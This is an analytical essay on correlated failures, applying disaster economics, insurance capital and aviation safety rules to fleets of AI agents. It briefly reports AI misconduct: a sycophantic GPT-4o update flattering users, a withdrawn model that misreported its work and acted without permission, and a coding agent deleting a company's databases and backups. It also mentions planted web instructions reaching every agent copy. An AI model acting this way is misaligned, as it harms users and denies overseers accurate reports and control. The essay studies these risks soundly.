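In *An adaptive regional input-output model*, Hallegatte (2008) simulated Louisiana's economy after Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

1. The hurricane destroys buildings and equipment, which reduces the amount each sector can produce.
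2. Sectors supply each other. One that produces less leaves its customers short of materials, and it also buys less from its own suppliers.
3. Owners order repairs. This creates work, but builders can increase their output only so far, so some of the damage remains for a long time.
4. Firms adapt, for example by working longer hours or buying from outside the state.
5. Output recovers as repairs and adaptation continue, and the indirect loss is the total shortfall along the way.

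For a direct loss of $107 billion, the model gave a total loss of $149 billion, so the indirect loss was $42 billion. Hallegatte then simulated smaller and larger hurricanes. When the direct loss was below $50 billion, the indirect loss was close to zero or negative, because undamaged firms had spare capacity and repairs brought in business. Above $50 billion, the total loss rose more than proportionally with the direct loss. At $200 billion of direct loss, the indirect loss was also about $200 billion.

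In 2015 Hallegatte gave three reasons for this pattern. Spare capacity can make up for a small loss of production but not a large one. Shortages spread further when more firms are affected. Rebuilding also takes longer after a large disaster, because builders and money are limited. After floods in 2002, Germany spent about 10 billion euros on rebuilding, equal to ten days of its total investment, yet the work took more than three years. Because of such delays, doubling the damage could roughly quadruple the lost output, as with the queue for responders.

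### One hurricane or ten

Suppose Louisiana suffers $200 billion of damage, either in one hurricane or in ten that each do $20 billion, with enough time between them to finish the repairs. In the model, the single hurricane costs about $400 billion in total, and the ten together cost about $200 billion. Simultaneity causes the additional $200 billion of harm, so the single hurricane is twice as bad even without giving simultaneous harm extra weight. If all ten struck in one season, builders would face most of the damage at once, and much of the difference would disappear.

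Four hurricanes of $50 billion each would also cost about $200 billion, so splitting the damage further would save nothing. Between $50 billion and $200 billion, direct loss rises fourfold and total loss eightfold, an exponent of 1.5. Below $50 billion, the exponent is about 1. An exponent of 2 would overstate the loss in both ranges.

Only the $107 billion is an estimate of damage that Katrina did. The $42 billion comes from the simulation, and the results for other sizes are for hypothetical hurricanes. Hallegatte reported that the model was consistent with the available data. But *Modeling the roles of heterogeneity, substitution, and inventories* (Hallegatte, 2012), a revised version, found the Katrina results "extremely sensitive" to several uncertain assumptions.

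One such assumption is how much help comes from elsewhere. *The Economics of Natural Disasters* (Hallegatte and Przyluski, 2010) notes that the simulated indirect losses fall rapidly if Louisiana can bring in workers, equipment and money from other states. Issa et al. (2025) also criticise studies using this kind of model for treating damaged homes as the real estate industry's productive equipment, which distorts that industry's recovery. The $50 billion threshold is therefore a rough figure for Louisiana, and other economies would have different thresholds.

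### Inputs that are hard to replace

Economists often estimate the effect of a shock to one industry with a proportional rule known as Hulten's theorem. If an industry's sales equal 5% of GDP, a 10% fall in its productivity should reduce GDP by about 0.5%. The rule holds for small shocks in an efficient economy. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show that the rule can be badly wrong for large shocks, partly because it doesn't account for how easily firms can replace one input with another. They find that including such effects almost triples the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

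A simple example shows why. Suppose an economy produces output Y from electricity, E, and everything else, K, each measured as a fraction of its normal amount:

Y = (0.05 × E^r + 0.95 × K^r)^(1/r)

Electricity accounts for 5% of costs, and r determines how easily other inputs can replace it. The table keeps K at its normal level and uses r = −4 when electricity is hard to replace and r = 0.5 when it is easy to replace.

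| Electricity lost for a year | Output lost, proportional rule | Output lost, hard to replace | Output lost, easy to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.28% | 0.25% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 13.1% | 2.9% |

If electricity is hard to replace, losing half of it for one year costs 13.1% of a year's output. Losing 5% in each of ten years removes the same amount of electricity but costs only 2.8% of a year's output in total. If electricity is easy to replace, the figures are 2.9% and 2.5%, so the timing hardly matters.

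People can meet a small power shortage by giving up the least valuable uses, such as lighting empty offices, but a large shortage stops factories. Hallegatte gives the example of a city with a million cars. If one car is lost, its owner can buy another that someone hardly drives, but if a large share are lost, people have to give up journeys that matter.

The numbers in the table are invented, and the tripled oil shock is a model's estimate, but the idea has some historical support. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) points out that rapid rises in the price of oil came before almost all American recessions and seem to have mattered more than the size of the oil industry would suggest.

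### What happened after real disasters

Repair prices do seem to rise when many people need repairs at once. Official figures that Hallegatte cites show a large and lasting rise in roofers' wages in a part of Florida that the 2004 hurricanes damaged heavily. But those hurricanes struck during a building boom, which could also have raised wages. When Hurricane Andrew hit south Florida in 1992, only half of the construction workers there had jobs, so there were more people free to do repairs. After a chemical explosion in Toulouse in 2001, glaziers came from all over France, but according to Hallegatte and Przyluski there were still too few of them, which made repairs slower and more expensive. (A 13% rise in cement prices that Hallegatte mentioned after Katrina was a forecast, not a measurement.)

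When prices rise, the extra money a homeowner pays goes to the roofer, so it is not entirely a loss to society. Higher prices can even reduce the total loss by encouraging roofers to work longer hours and attracting more of them from other regions.

Evidence on whole economies is mixed. *When does a disaster become a systemic event?* (2018) reports that the average disaster usually has small indirect effects on GDP, and that models of how sectors supply each other tend to overestimate these effects. The economist Albala-Bertrand studied 28 disasters in 26 countries and found that growth rose after most of them, but several later studies found that disasters reduce growth. Hallegatte and Przyluski suggest that both findings could be right if small disasters raise growth and large ones reduce it, which would fit the threshold in the Louisiana model. They also cite a study of American counties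 struck by hurricanes, where growth fell by an average of 0.79 percentage points that year and rose by only 0.22 points the year after.

However, GDP is a poor measure of these losses because it can change little even when the people affected lose a lot. It counts the work of rebuilding a house but doesn't subtract the house a storm destroyed, and a disaster that ruins one town may not show up in a large country's total.

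### What carries over to software failures

A software failure usually destroys no property, so nearly all the loss is indirect. The $50 billion threshold is measured in destroyed property, so it has no obvious equivalent for an AI fleet. A shortage of builders doesn't delay a software fix either, although technicians can be scarce if they have to repair machines by hand, as they had to after the CrowdStrike failure.

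The result about hard-to-replace inputs applies better to AI. *Modeling the Role of Inventories and Heterogeneity* separates essential supplies that firms can't store, such as electricity and water, from those they can keep in stock. A hospital can store a month's supply of bandages, but it can't store an AI agent's decisions in advance, so an AI outage is more like a power cut than a shortage of materials. Its cost would then depend on whether people or other software could do the same work.

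Power cuts can cost far more than the lost electricity is worth. Hallegatte and Przyluski describe a simulation of a two-week blackout in Los Angeles, in which the lost electricity was worth about $250 million but the total cost was about $13 billion. The cost fell to $2.8 billion when the simulation assumed that firms could easily make up the lost work later. An office can process Monday's invoices on Tuesday, but a restaurant can't go back and serve Monday's lunches. Most software outages last hours rather than two weeks, which leaves less work to catch up on.

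The blackout was simulated, but there is also evidence from real disasters that businesses stop operating when their own property is intact. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles, a survey asked small businesses why they had closed. The most common reason, given by 65%, was the need to clean up, followed by loss of electricity, employees being unable to get to work, and loss of telephones.

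Some software failures destroy data that people have to rebuild. In April 2026 an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the databases and backups of a company called PocketOS. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), the latest surviving copy was three months old. If an agent did this to thousands of companies on the same day, they would compete for the same data recovery specialists, as homeowners compete for roofers after a storm.

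### Why common failures cost insurers more

Simultaneous losses can also cost more because an insurer must keep more money available to pay for them. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance per year of making a $1 million claim. Expected claims are $100 million a year. If the companies' agents fail independently, as in fleet A, claims exceed $130 million less than once in 200 years. If they all fail together, as in fleet B, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

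| | Independent failures | One common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a very bad year | $130 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $30 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 5% | $1.5 million | $495 million |
| Total cost of cover a year | $101.5 million | $595 million |

The 5% is an assumed return for investors who leave their money at risk. At that return, insuring against the common failure costs almost six times as much, even though expected claims are the same. An insurer that doesn't hold enough capital will go bankrupt when the common failure happens, and its customers won't be paid in full.

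AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon drew a similar contrast. He thought insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but worried that a fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

### Insurers' moves to exclude AI

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the large insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from companies' policies. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to claims resulting from any use of AI. AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately.

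The Tom's Hardware article *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* links these requests to concern about correlated losses. But an exclusion for any use of AI removes cover for isolated failures as well as correlated ones. Insurers were also reacting to individual lawsuits, such as a solar company suing Google for more than $110 million over false statements in an AI summary. The requests are therefore only weak evidence that insurers object to simultaneous losses in particular.

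In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI, including one that applies to injury and property damage. Many leading insurers have filed to adopt the wording, according to The National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, and Berkley has introduced a broad exclusion of its own. In April, though, the law firm Jones Day wrote in *A-Eye On Coverage* (2026) that traditional policies still covered many AI losses.

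Cyber insurers have moved in the opposite direction. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading ones now explicitly cover AI-related losses, though often with a much lower limit than the rest of the policy. Another insurer, Cowbell, plans to sell separate AI liability cover to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

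The largest AI companies still can't buy as much insurance as they want. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that they would buy billions of dollars of coverage, but the reinsurer Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million. Some people in the industry want the American government to cover the largest losses.

Some cyber insurers have excluded losses from a single AI failure that affects many customers at once. Under such a policy, a company could recover its losses if its agent failed alone, but not if the same agent also failed at thousands of other companies that day.

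## How much harm does learning between failures prevent?

When an AI agent used by many companies fails at one of them first, its developer can find the fault and fix it at the others before it does more damage. If the agent fails at all of them on the same day, the developer may learn just as much, but too late to help any of them.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent share a defect, and each copy would harm one person at a random time within the next year. The harms would arrive at about 2.7 a day, and the first would come after about nine hours on average. If engineers install a working fix d days after the first harm, the expected number of harms is

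1 + 999 × d/365

With a fix after one week, the total is about 20. If nobody detects the fault for three months, but it is fixed as soon as it is detected, the total is about 250. If all the copies had failed at once, the total would have been 1,000.

The fix may also fail. If it has a 50% chance of working and the engineers try only once, the expected number of harms is 510, halfway between 20 and 1,000. The expected number is also 510 if the fix is certain to work but prevents only half of the remaining harms. If the engineers notice each failed fix and try again, and each attempt takes a week and has the same 50% chance of working, the expected number falls to about 40.

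| Time from a harm to a fix | Fix always works | Works half the time, one attempt | Works half the time, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 20 | 510 | 40 |
| Three months | 250 | 625 | 470 |
| No time, because all copies fail at once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Learning from a failure prevents more harm when the repair is quick compared with the period over which the harms are spread. Suppose a flaw would cause 1,000 harms if nobody fixed it, and the fix takes a week from the first harm. The fix would prevent none of them if they all fell within a day, but all except about three if they were spread evenly over ten years.

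Learning also helps only if later failures would have had the same cause. If a different flaw causes each of fleet A's deaths, repairing one doesn't prevent the next. Someone also has to recognise the first harm as a sign of a fault. The Post Office failed to do this with Horizon for many years.

### The de Havilland Comet

The Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of its time, so its cabin had to withstand an unusually large difference in air pressure. The timeline comes from the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) and *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

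| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 May 1952 | The Comet enters passenger service |
| 2 May 1953 | A Comet breaks up in a storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. An Indian inquiry blames the storm |
| 10 January 1954 | A Comet breaks up in good weather near Elba, killing 35. The airline BOAC suspends its Comet services |
| 23 March 1954 | Comets return to service, although nobody has found the cause |
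| 8 April 1954 | A Comet breaks up near Naples, killing 21. BOAC suspends services again |
| 12 April 1954 | The British government announces that it has withdrawn the Comet's certificate |
| 1958 | The redesigned Comet 4 begins commercial flights |

After the Elba crash, a committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board looked for possible causes. It thought fire was the most likely, but ordered modifications to guard against several others too. It had steel plates fitted around the turbines, although no turbine blade had ever failed. The board's chairman told the minister that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested".

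The committee considered metal fatigue, the gradual cracking that repeated loads cause, but mainly in the wings. It thought fatigue much less likely in the cabin, where the load changed less often. De Havilland's chief designer and chief structural engineer didn't suspect the cabin either, because the company had pressurised a test section about 18,000 times before it failed, far more often than any Comet had flown. Flights resumed while much of the wreckage was still on the seabed. The front of the cabin reached investigators a week after the Naples crash.

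Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment suspected the cabin because the two aircraft had broken up at similar heights and a similar time after leaving Rome, and because the modifications seemed to have ruled out many other causes. They put a Comet in a tank of water and pumped more water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. This aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After another 1,830 simulated ones, the cabin split at the corner of a window.

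According to the FAA, de Havilland's test was misleading because the company had previously subjected the same test section to twice the normal pressure. This made the metal around the window corners more resistant to fatigue than the same metal in aircraft in service.

The Comet shows that one failure may not be enough to reveal a fault. The first repair took ten weeks and didn't work. If the Comets had stayed on the ground until someone found the cause, the 21 people on the Naples flight would have lived. But the inquiry blamed nobody for resuming flights, because airlines didn't normally ground every aircraft of a type after one unexplained accident. That practice makes sense when most accidents have causes specific to one aircraft, but it is dangerous when the whole fleet shares a fault. The Boeing 737 MAX also had a second fatal crash before regulators grounded it.

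There was time to learn partly because no two Comets were exactly alike. The cabins failed after 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights, and the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report attributes such differences to small variations in factors such as metal thickness. Experience suggested that, among many such cabins, the strongest would survive at least nine times as many flights as the weakest. Copies of an AI model don't vary like this, so their failures are spread out only if the copies face different situations, or face the same one at different times.

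The repair was fairly simple. *"Slight" Changes Needed*, a newspaper report from November 1954, describes evidence from Sir Arnold Hall, who led the investigation, that the Comet needed only a thicker skin and some strengthening of the fuselage and wings. Even so, the Comet took four years to return to commercial service. The lesson also spread beyond de Havilland. From 1956, British rules required manufacturers to test a complete cabin for fatigue that they had not already used in strength tests.

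### Do organisations learn from their failures?

The calculation assumes that the people in charge learn from the first harm, but the evidence that organisations generally do so is weaker than it first appears.

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, that knowledge gained from failure faded more slowly, and that the size of a failure affected how well organisations learned from it. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) reports that organisations that failed spectacularly often did better in the long run. A fleet-wide disaster might therefore teach developers more than a single harm, but the lesson would benefit only later fleets.

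*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* challenges the method used in this study and several similar ones. Researchers often test whether the chance of failure depends on how many successes and failures an organisation has already had. The paper applied this test to random data, in which each of 1,000 attempts had a 1% chance of failure whatever had happened before. The test still found strong evidence of learning.

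One reason is that, when attempts are grouped by the number of earlier failures, every group except the last must end with a failure, because a failure starts the next group. The failure therefore comes when the count of past successes is highest for that group. The count of past failures then goes up by one, and another run of successes usually begins. The test wrongly counts this pattern as an effect of experience.

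The paper then applied a corrected test to about 112,000 American liver transplants. When a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day, on a base rate of about 1%. Deaths further back made no clear difference. This is no evidence of learning, but it doesn't rule it out. Transplant patients die for many reasons, so one death may reveal little about the next. The test also covered only the previous ten operations, or about three months at an average centre, so it would have missed slower improvements.

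Organisations can learn from small failures with less harm than from large ones. Madsen recommends doing so, according to Morgan in *Learning From Failed Attempts*. But *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* cites a study by Tucker and Edmondson, who watched how nurses dealt with everyday problems and found that hospitals were not learning from these problems. Edmondson also asked executives what share of their organisations' failures were really someone's fault. They usually said 2–5%, but admitted treating 70–90% as if they were, and staff who expect blame have good reason to keep quiet about failures.

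An AI developer can record what its agents do, so it depends less on people to report mistakes. But someone still has to look at the records, and OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare breach.

### Staged release

Developers can also create an interval on purpose. In a staged release, they install an update on a few copies, watch for problems, and move on to a larger group only if they find none. If CrowdStrike had done this in July 2024, its faulty update would have crashed the first group of computers and the company could have withheld it from the rest.

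How much a trial reveals depends on the defect. The table shows the chance that at least one harm occurs during the trial.

| When the defect does harm | 10 copies for a week | 100 copies for four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the update is installed | 100% | 100% |
| At a random time within a year for each copy | 18% | Over 99.9% |
| When a shared trigger occurs, once in 1,000 years on average | 0.002% | 0.008% |

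The smaller trial would stop a defect like CrowdStrike's after ten harms instead of 1,000. It would usually miss the defect in the 1,000-copy example, while the larger trial would almost certainly catch it. Neither trial would help much against fleet B's common failure.

A staged release gives copies an update at different times, but they can still all meet the condition that triggers a fault at once. A fault that appears only on 1 January will go unnoticed through every stage of an October release, then affect every copy on the same day. If all the copies consult the same web page, a malicious instruction added to it after the release could reach them all within hours. A rare event can also affect many copies at once, as the San Francisco power cut affected Waymo's cars.

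Engineers can look for such faults by setting a test copy's clock forward or simulating a power cut. But they have to think of the trigger first, and the Comet committee missed the real cause.

Staging also delays repairs. In the 1,000-copy example, if engineers had a fix ready after a week but took four more weeks to install it everywhere, the number of harms could rise from 20 to as many as 97. A developer therefore has to weigh the harm from waiting against the risk that the fix is faulty and fails in every copy at once.

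### One fix for every copy

A lesson can spread much faster among copies of an AI model than among people. If 1,000 doctors share a mistaken belief about a drug, each has to hear about the first victim and change what they prescribe. If only half do so within a week, the expected number of harms is still about 510. An AI developer can retrain a model once and replace every copy, or return every copy to an earlier version (a rollback).

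OpenAI did the latter in April 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. The model tried too hard to please users, flattering them and encouraging their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
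| Sunday 27 April | The problem is clear, and OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI finished rolling back the GPT-4o update about five days after the release began. The Comet took four years to return, partly because no earlier version existed without the fault. If a fix arrived five days after the first harm in the 1,000-copy example, about 15 harms would occur in total. But the harms in that example occur at random times over a year, whereas the GPT-4o update reached everyone in about a day, before OpenAI recognised the problem.

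OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company judged such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also started using to train the model. A trial that measures approval is unlikely to reveal that a model is sycophantic. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. A staged release therefore works only if someone tests for the relevant problems at each stage.

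The rollback may also have been incomplete. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blaming "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". If he was right, undoing only the latest one would have left some of the problem in place. OpenAI said at the time that it was still testing further fixes.

Retraining can also improve one kind of behaviour and make another worse. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. The model was reportedly less lazy, but it had become less honest about what it had done and more prone to pressing on with a task without asking the user's permission (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model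 within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily (Boston 25 News, 2026, *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns*). An AI fleet can therefore lose a lesson when its developer replaces the model, much as an organisation can when experienced staff leave.

OpenAI withheld the model, so its users never encountered these faults. But a developer runs copies of a model before releasing it. Boston 25 News reports that many of the known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never planned to release.

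## How aviation's one-in-a-billion target depends on the size of the fleet

If a fault harms all its victims on the first day, nobody can learn from the first case in time to protect the others, so a developer needs a limit on how likely such a fault may be. Aviation regulators set such a limit for aircraft systems. A failure that would destroy an aircraft should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Unlike most criterion lines, this limit doesn't get stricter as the possible death toll rises, so it is the same for an aircraft carrying ten people as for one carrying 500.

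### Where one in a billion comes from

The one-in-a-billion target goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current American guidance for manufacturers, British regulators derived it in three steps.

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly a tenth of them were due to aircraft systems, so a new design should have no more than one such accident in 10 million hours.
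3. Adding up the probabilities of every dangerous failure was impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share of the total.

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was an assumption, and modern aircraft may have more. An aircraft with 300 could meet the limit for each and still have three accidents in 10 million hours. Because failure data are imprecise, the FAA also accepts a calculated probability of up to three times the limit. The FAA has kept the numbers used for Concorde because aircraft designed under its guidance have proved acceptably safe, but it warns that they are not goals for the accident rate.

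The same guidance sets milder limits for less serious failures.

| Class of failure | Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious injury or death for a small number | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

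The limit is a hundred times stricter for the last class than for the one before it, but within the last class it doesn't tighten as the number of deaths rises. A failure that would kill 300 people may happen as often as one that would kill two, which allows 150 times as many expected deaths. The rule resembles the flat part of the dam guidelines in this way. One practical reason may be that a failure that prevents a safe landing can kill everyone on board, so the toll depends on how many people are on the flight.

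The rule, known as 25.1309, also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. Several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) extended the rule to pairs of failures in which one could stay hidden for more than one flight. Under the guidance, a manufacturer can limit the danger by keeping the hidden failure's rate, multiplied by the time between checks, no higher than 1 in 1,000. For example, if a backup valve fails once in 100,000 hours, it needs a check at least every 100 hours.

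### Not expected in the life of the fleet

The FAA also defines the catastrophic limit in words. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. Whether a probability of one in a billion per hour meets this definition depends on how many hours the fleet will fly:

expected occurrences = probability per hour × number of aircraft × hours each aircraft flies

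The table assumes that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, and that one failure condition is exactly at the limit.

| Aircraft of the type | Total flight hours | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 30 million | 0.03 | 3% |
| 4,800 | 288 million | 0.29 | 25% |

For a fleet of 20 aircraft, a failure condition that meets the numerical limit also meets the verbal standard, "not expected in the life of the fleet." For 4,800 aircraft, a condition that meets the limit still has a one-in-four chance of destroying an aircraft, and if 100 conditions were all at the limit, the fleet would have about 29 catastrophes. The limit per hour stays the same as the fleet grows, while the verbal standard becomes harder to meet. The FAA gives the verbal standard priority, so meeting the numerical limit isn't enough if experience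 indicates that the failure can happen.

A manufacturer has to show that it meets the one-in-a-billion target only for the type it wants approved, although the FAA aims for no airliner of any type to suffer a catastrophic failure. If two types contained the same faulty computer, each type would have its own allowance for risk. An AI developer could likewise use one base model in ten products and assess each product as a separate fleet.

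### Shared faults and software errors

The FAA defines the average probability of a failure as the number of times it is likely to occur over the lifetimes of all aircraft of that type, divided by their total flight hours. This average doesn't depend on when the failures happen, so three aircraft lost in one afternoon count the same as three lost in different decades.

Taking a low average to mean rare, isolated crashes therefore assumes that aircraft fail independently. That assumption is reasonable for a fault like a worn valve. The guidance tells engineers to look for common causes, but it focuses on those that affect several systems on the same aircraft, such as a burst pressure vessel that damages both a control system and its backup.

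Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from the record of similar pumps, but software is harder to assess. A software error is in every copy from installation, and it does harm whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. For complex systems, the FAA considers it impossible or impractical to test every state, so it accepts what it calls development assurance instead. Manufacturers specify what the software must do, check that the specification is complete, and verify that the software meets it, with more rigour where a malfunction would be more serious. This process gives regulators confidence in the software but doesn't produce a failure rate.

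The one-in-a-billion figure applies mainly to hardware that fails at random. An AI fleet's shared faults would mostly be the kind that aviation handles through development standards. Those standards would be hard to apply to language models because nobody can fully specify how one should respond to every request.

### The estimate for the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. In October 2018, apparently after receiving false data from a faulty sensor, it put Lion Air Flight 610 into a fatal dive. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to make sure pilots knew how to recover from such a dive, but the order didn't mention MCAS.

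On 3 December the FAA estimated that if Boeing never corrected the software, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft could have as many as 15 fatal crashes over its life (FlightGlobal, 2019). AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) adds that the FAA expected 99 out of 100 crews to react correctly within 10 seconds.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software, which it was due to finish by July 2019. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the five months after the Lion Air crash, which brought the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for the same reason. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet on 13 March.

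Assuming again that each aircraft flies 60,000 hours, 15 crashes amount to about 52 per billion flight hours, or 52 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Spread over 4,800 aircraft and 20 years, they also amount to one crash per 6,400 years of a single aircraft's service. With about 400 aircraft flying, the chance of another crash before July would have been about 4%, which may help explain why the FAA thought it could wait. Steve Dickson, who became head of the agency later in 2019, said it had made the estimate of 15 crashes to decide how quickly to require a fix. He defended the decision not to ground the fleet, saying the agency had thought its November order was sufficient, according to Aerospace America.

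On these figures, the chance of a crash between the estimate and 10 March was between 1% and 2%. The FAA may have been very unlucky, but there is evidence that it was too optimistic. The House Transportation Committee reports that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had called the result "catastrophic". If the FAA had assumed that 10% of crews would fail to react in time, instead of 1%, the same method would have predicted about 150 crashes. The estimate of 15 crashes depended on assigning a probability to crew error, which the FAA's 2024 guidance says is not currently feasible.

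In February 2019, a senior FAA official described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". Every 737 MAX had the same software, but the model's two crashes came more than four months apart because each depended on false data from that aircraft's own sensor.

### The Airbus A320 recall

Regulators reacted faster in 2025, after an incident in which nobody died. An Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots and briefly lost a little altitude. The autopilot stayed on, and the rest of the flight was normal. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) says this was probably a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark on 30 October.

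Airbus suspected a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that make an aircraft pitch and roll. In the worst case, the fault could have moved the elevators sharply enough to overload the aircraft's structure, according to *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) from EASA, Europe's aviation regulator. The directive updated an order that EASA issued on 28 November, 29 days after the flight. That order required airlines to replace or modify the computer before an affected aircraft's next flight, except for short trips without passengers to a place where engineers could do the work.

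The recall involved about 6,000 aircraft. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reports that Airbus found intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) says the repair for newer aircraft mostly meant undoing a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, while older aircraft were thought to need new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of labour per aircraft, at a cost of $255, excluding parts.

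Failures from this fault could have come closer together than those from the 737 MAX fault, because a sensor fails on one aircraft, while a burst of solar radiation can reach many aircraft in the same hours. Each computer would still have failed only if its own data were corrupted, so the failures would probably have come in clusters rather than all at once. EASA's directive gives no probabilities, so we don't know how large a cluster might have been.

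Differences between aircraft also limited how many the fault could affect. The American order covered 2,007 aircraft, but only about 550 had a configuration that might need the repair.

### One in a billion for 30,000 agents

AI fleets can build up operating hours much faster than airlines do. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on one of its internal platforms. At that rate, they would run for about 263 million agent-hours in a year (30,000 × 8,760). The 4,800 aircraft in the earlier table would take 18 years to fly that many hours.

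At a probability of one in a billion per agent-hour, a single kind of catastrophic failure would happen 0.26 times a year on average. With 100 kinds of failure, each at that probability, there would be 26 catastrophes a year. To have as few catastrophes as the 4,800 aircraft, the agents would need a limit of about one in 18 billion. Most of these agents probably couldn't kill anyone, so this is a calculation of exposure, not a forecast.

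An hour may also be the wrong unit. MathPages, a website on mathematics, compares two aircraft systems that both just meet the hourly limit on ten-hour flights. In one, the risk grows with the length of the flight, and in the other it is the same for every flight. On two-hour flights, the first system still meets the limit, but the second system's risk is five times the limit because the aircraft makes five times as many flights in the same number of hours. If an AI agent's risk similarly comes from each action it takes, doubling its speed doubles its risk per hour.

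A developer would also find it hard to check that its agents met the limit. To be 95% confident from experience alone, it would need about 3 billion agent-hours without a catastrophe, which would take 30,000 agents more than 11 years. This calculation assumes that each hour is an independent test. If a fault depends on a condition that every copy meets at the same moment, 30,000 copies running for an hour provide little more evidence than one copy.

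The average is also the same whether the agents fail separately or together. In every row of the next table, the probability of failure is one in a billion per agent-hour.

| Agents that fail together | Average time between events |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 years |
| 100 | 380 years |
| 30,000 | 114,000 years |

The table counts each agent's failure separately, as the FAA does for each aircraft. A developer that recorded a failure of all 30,000 agents as one occurrence would calculate a rate 30,000 times too low.

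Fleets A and B, with their 1,000 medical agents, also have identical averages. Each agent has about a 1-in-9-million chance per hour of killing its patient. If an analyst treats every agent as an aircraft with one passenger, each failure is hazardous rather than catastrophic, and both fleets come close enough to the 1-in-10-million limit to pass. If the analyst instead classifies each failure by everyone it kills, fleet B's common fault is catastrophic and 114 times as likely as the one-in-a-billion limit allows, while fleet A still passes. Aviation's rule can therefore treat simultaneous deaths more strictly only if the analyst counts deaths beyond a single aircraft when deciding how serious a failure is.

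## What stock market circuit breakers show about halting a whole fleet

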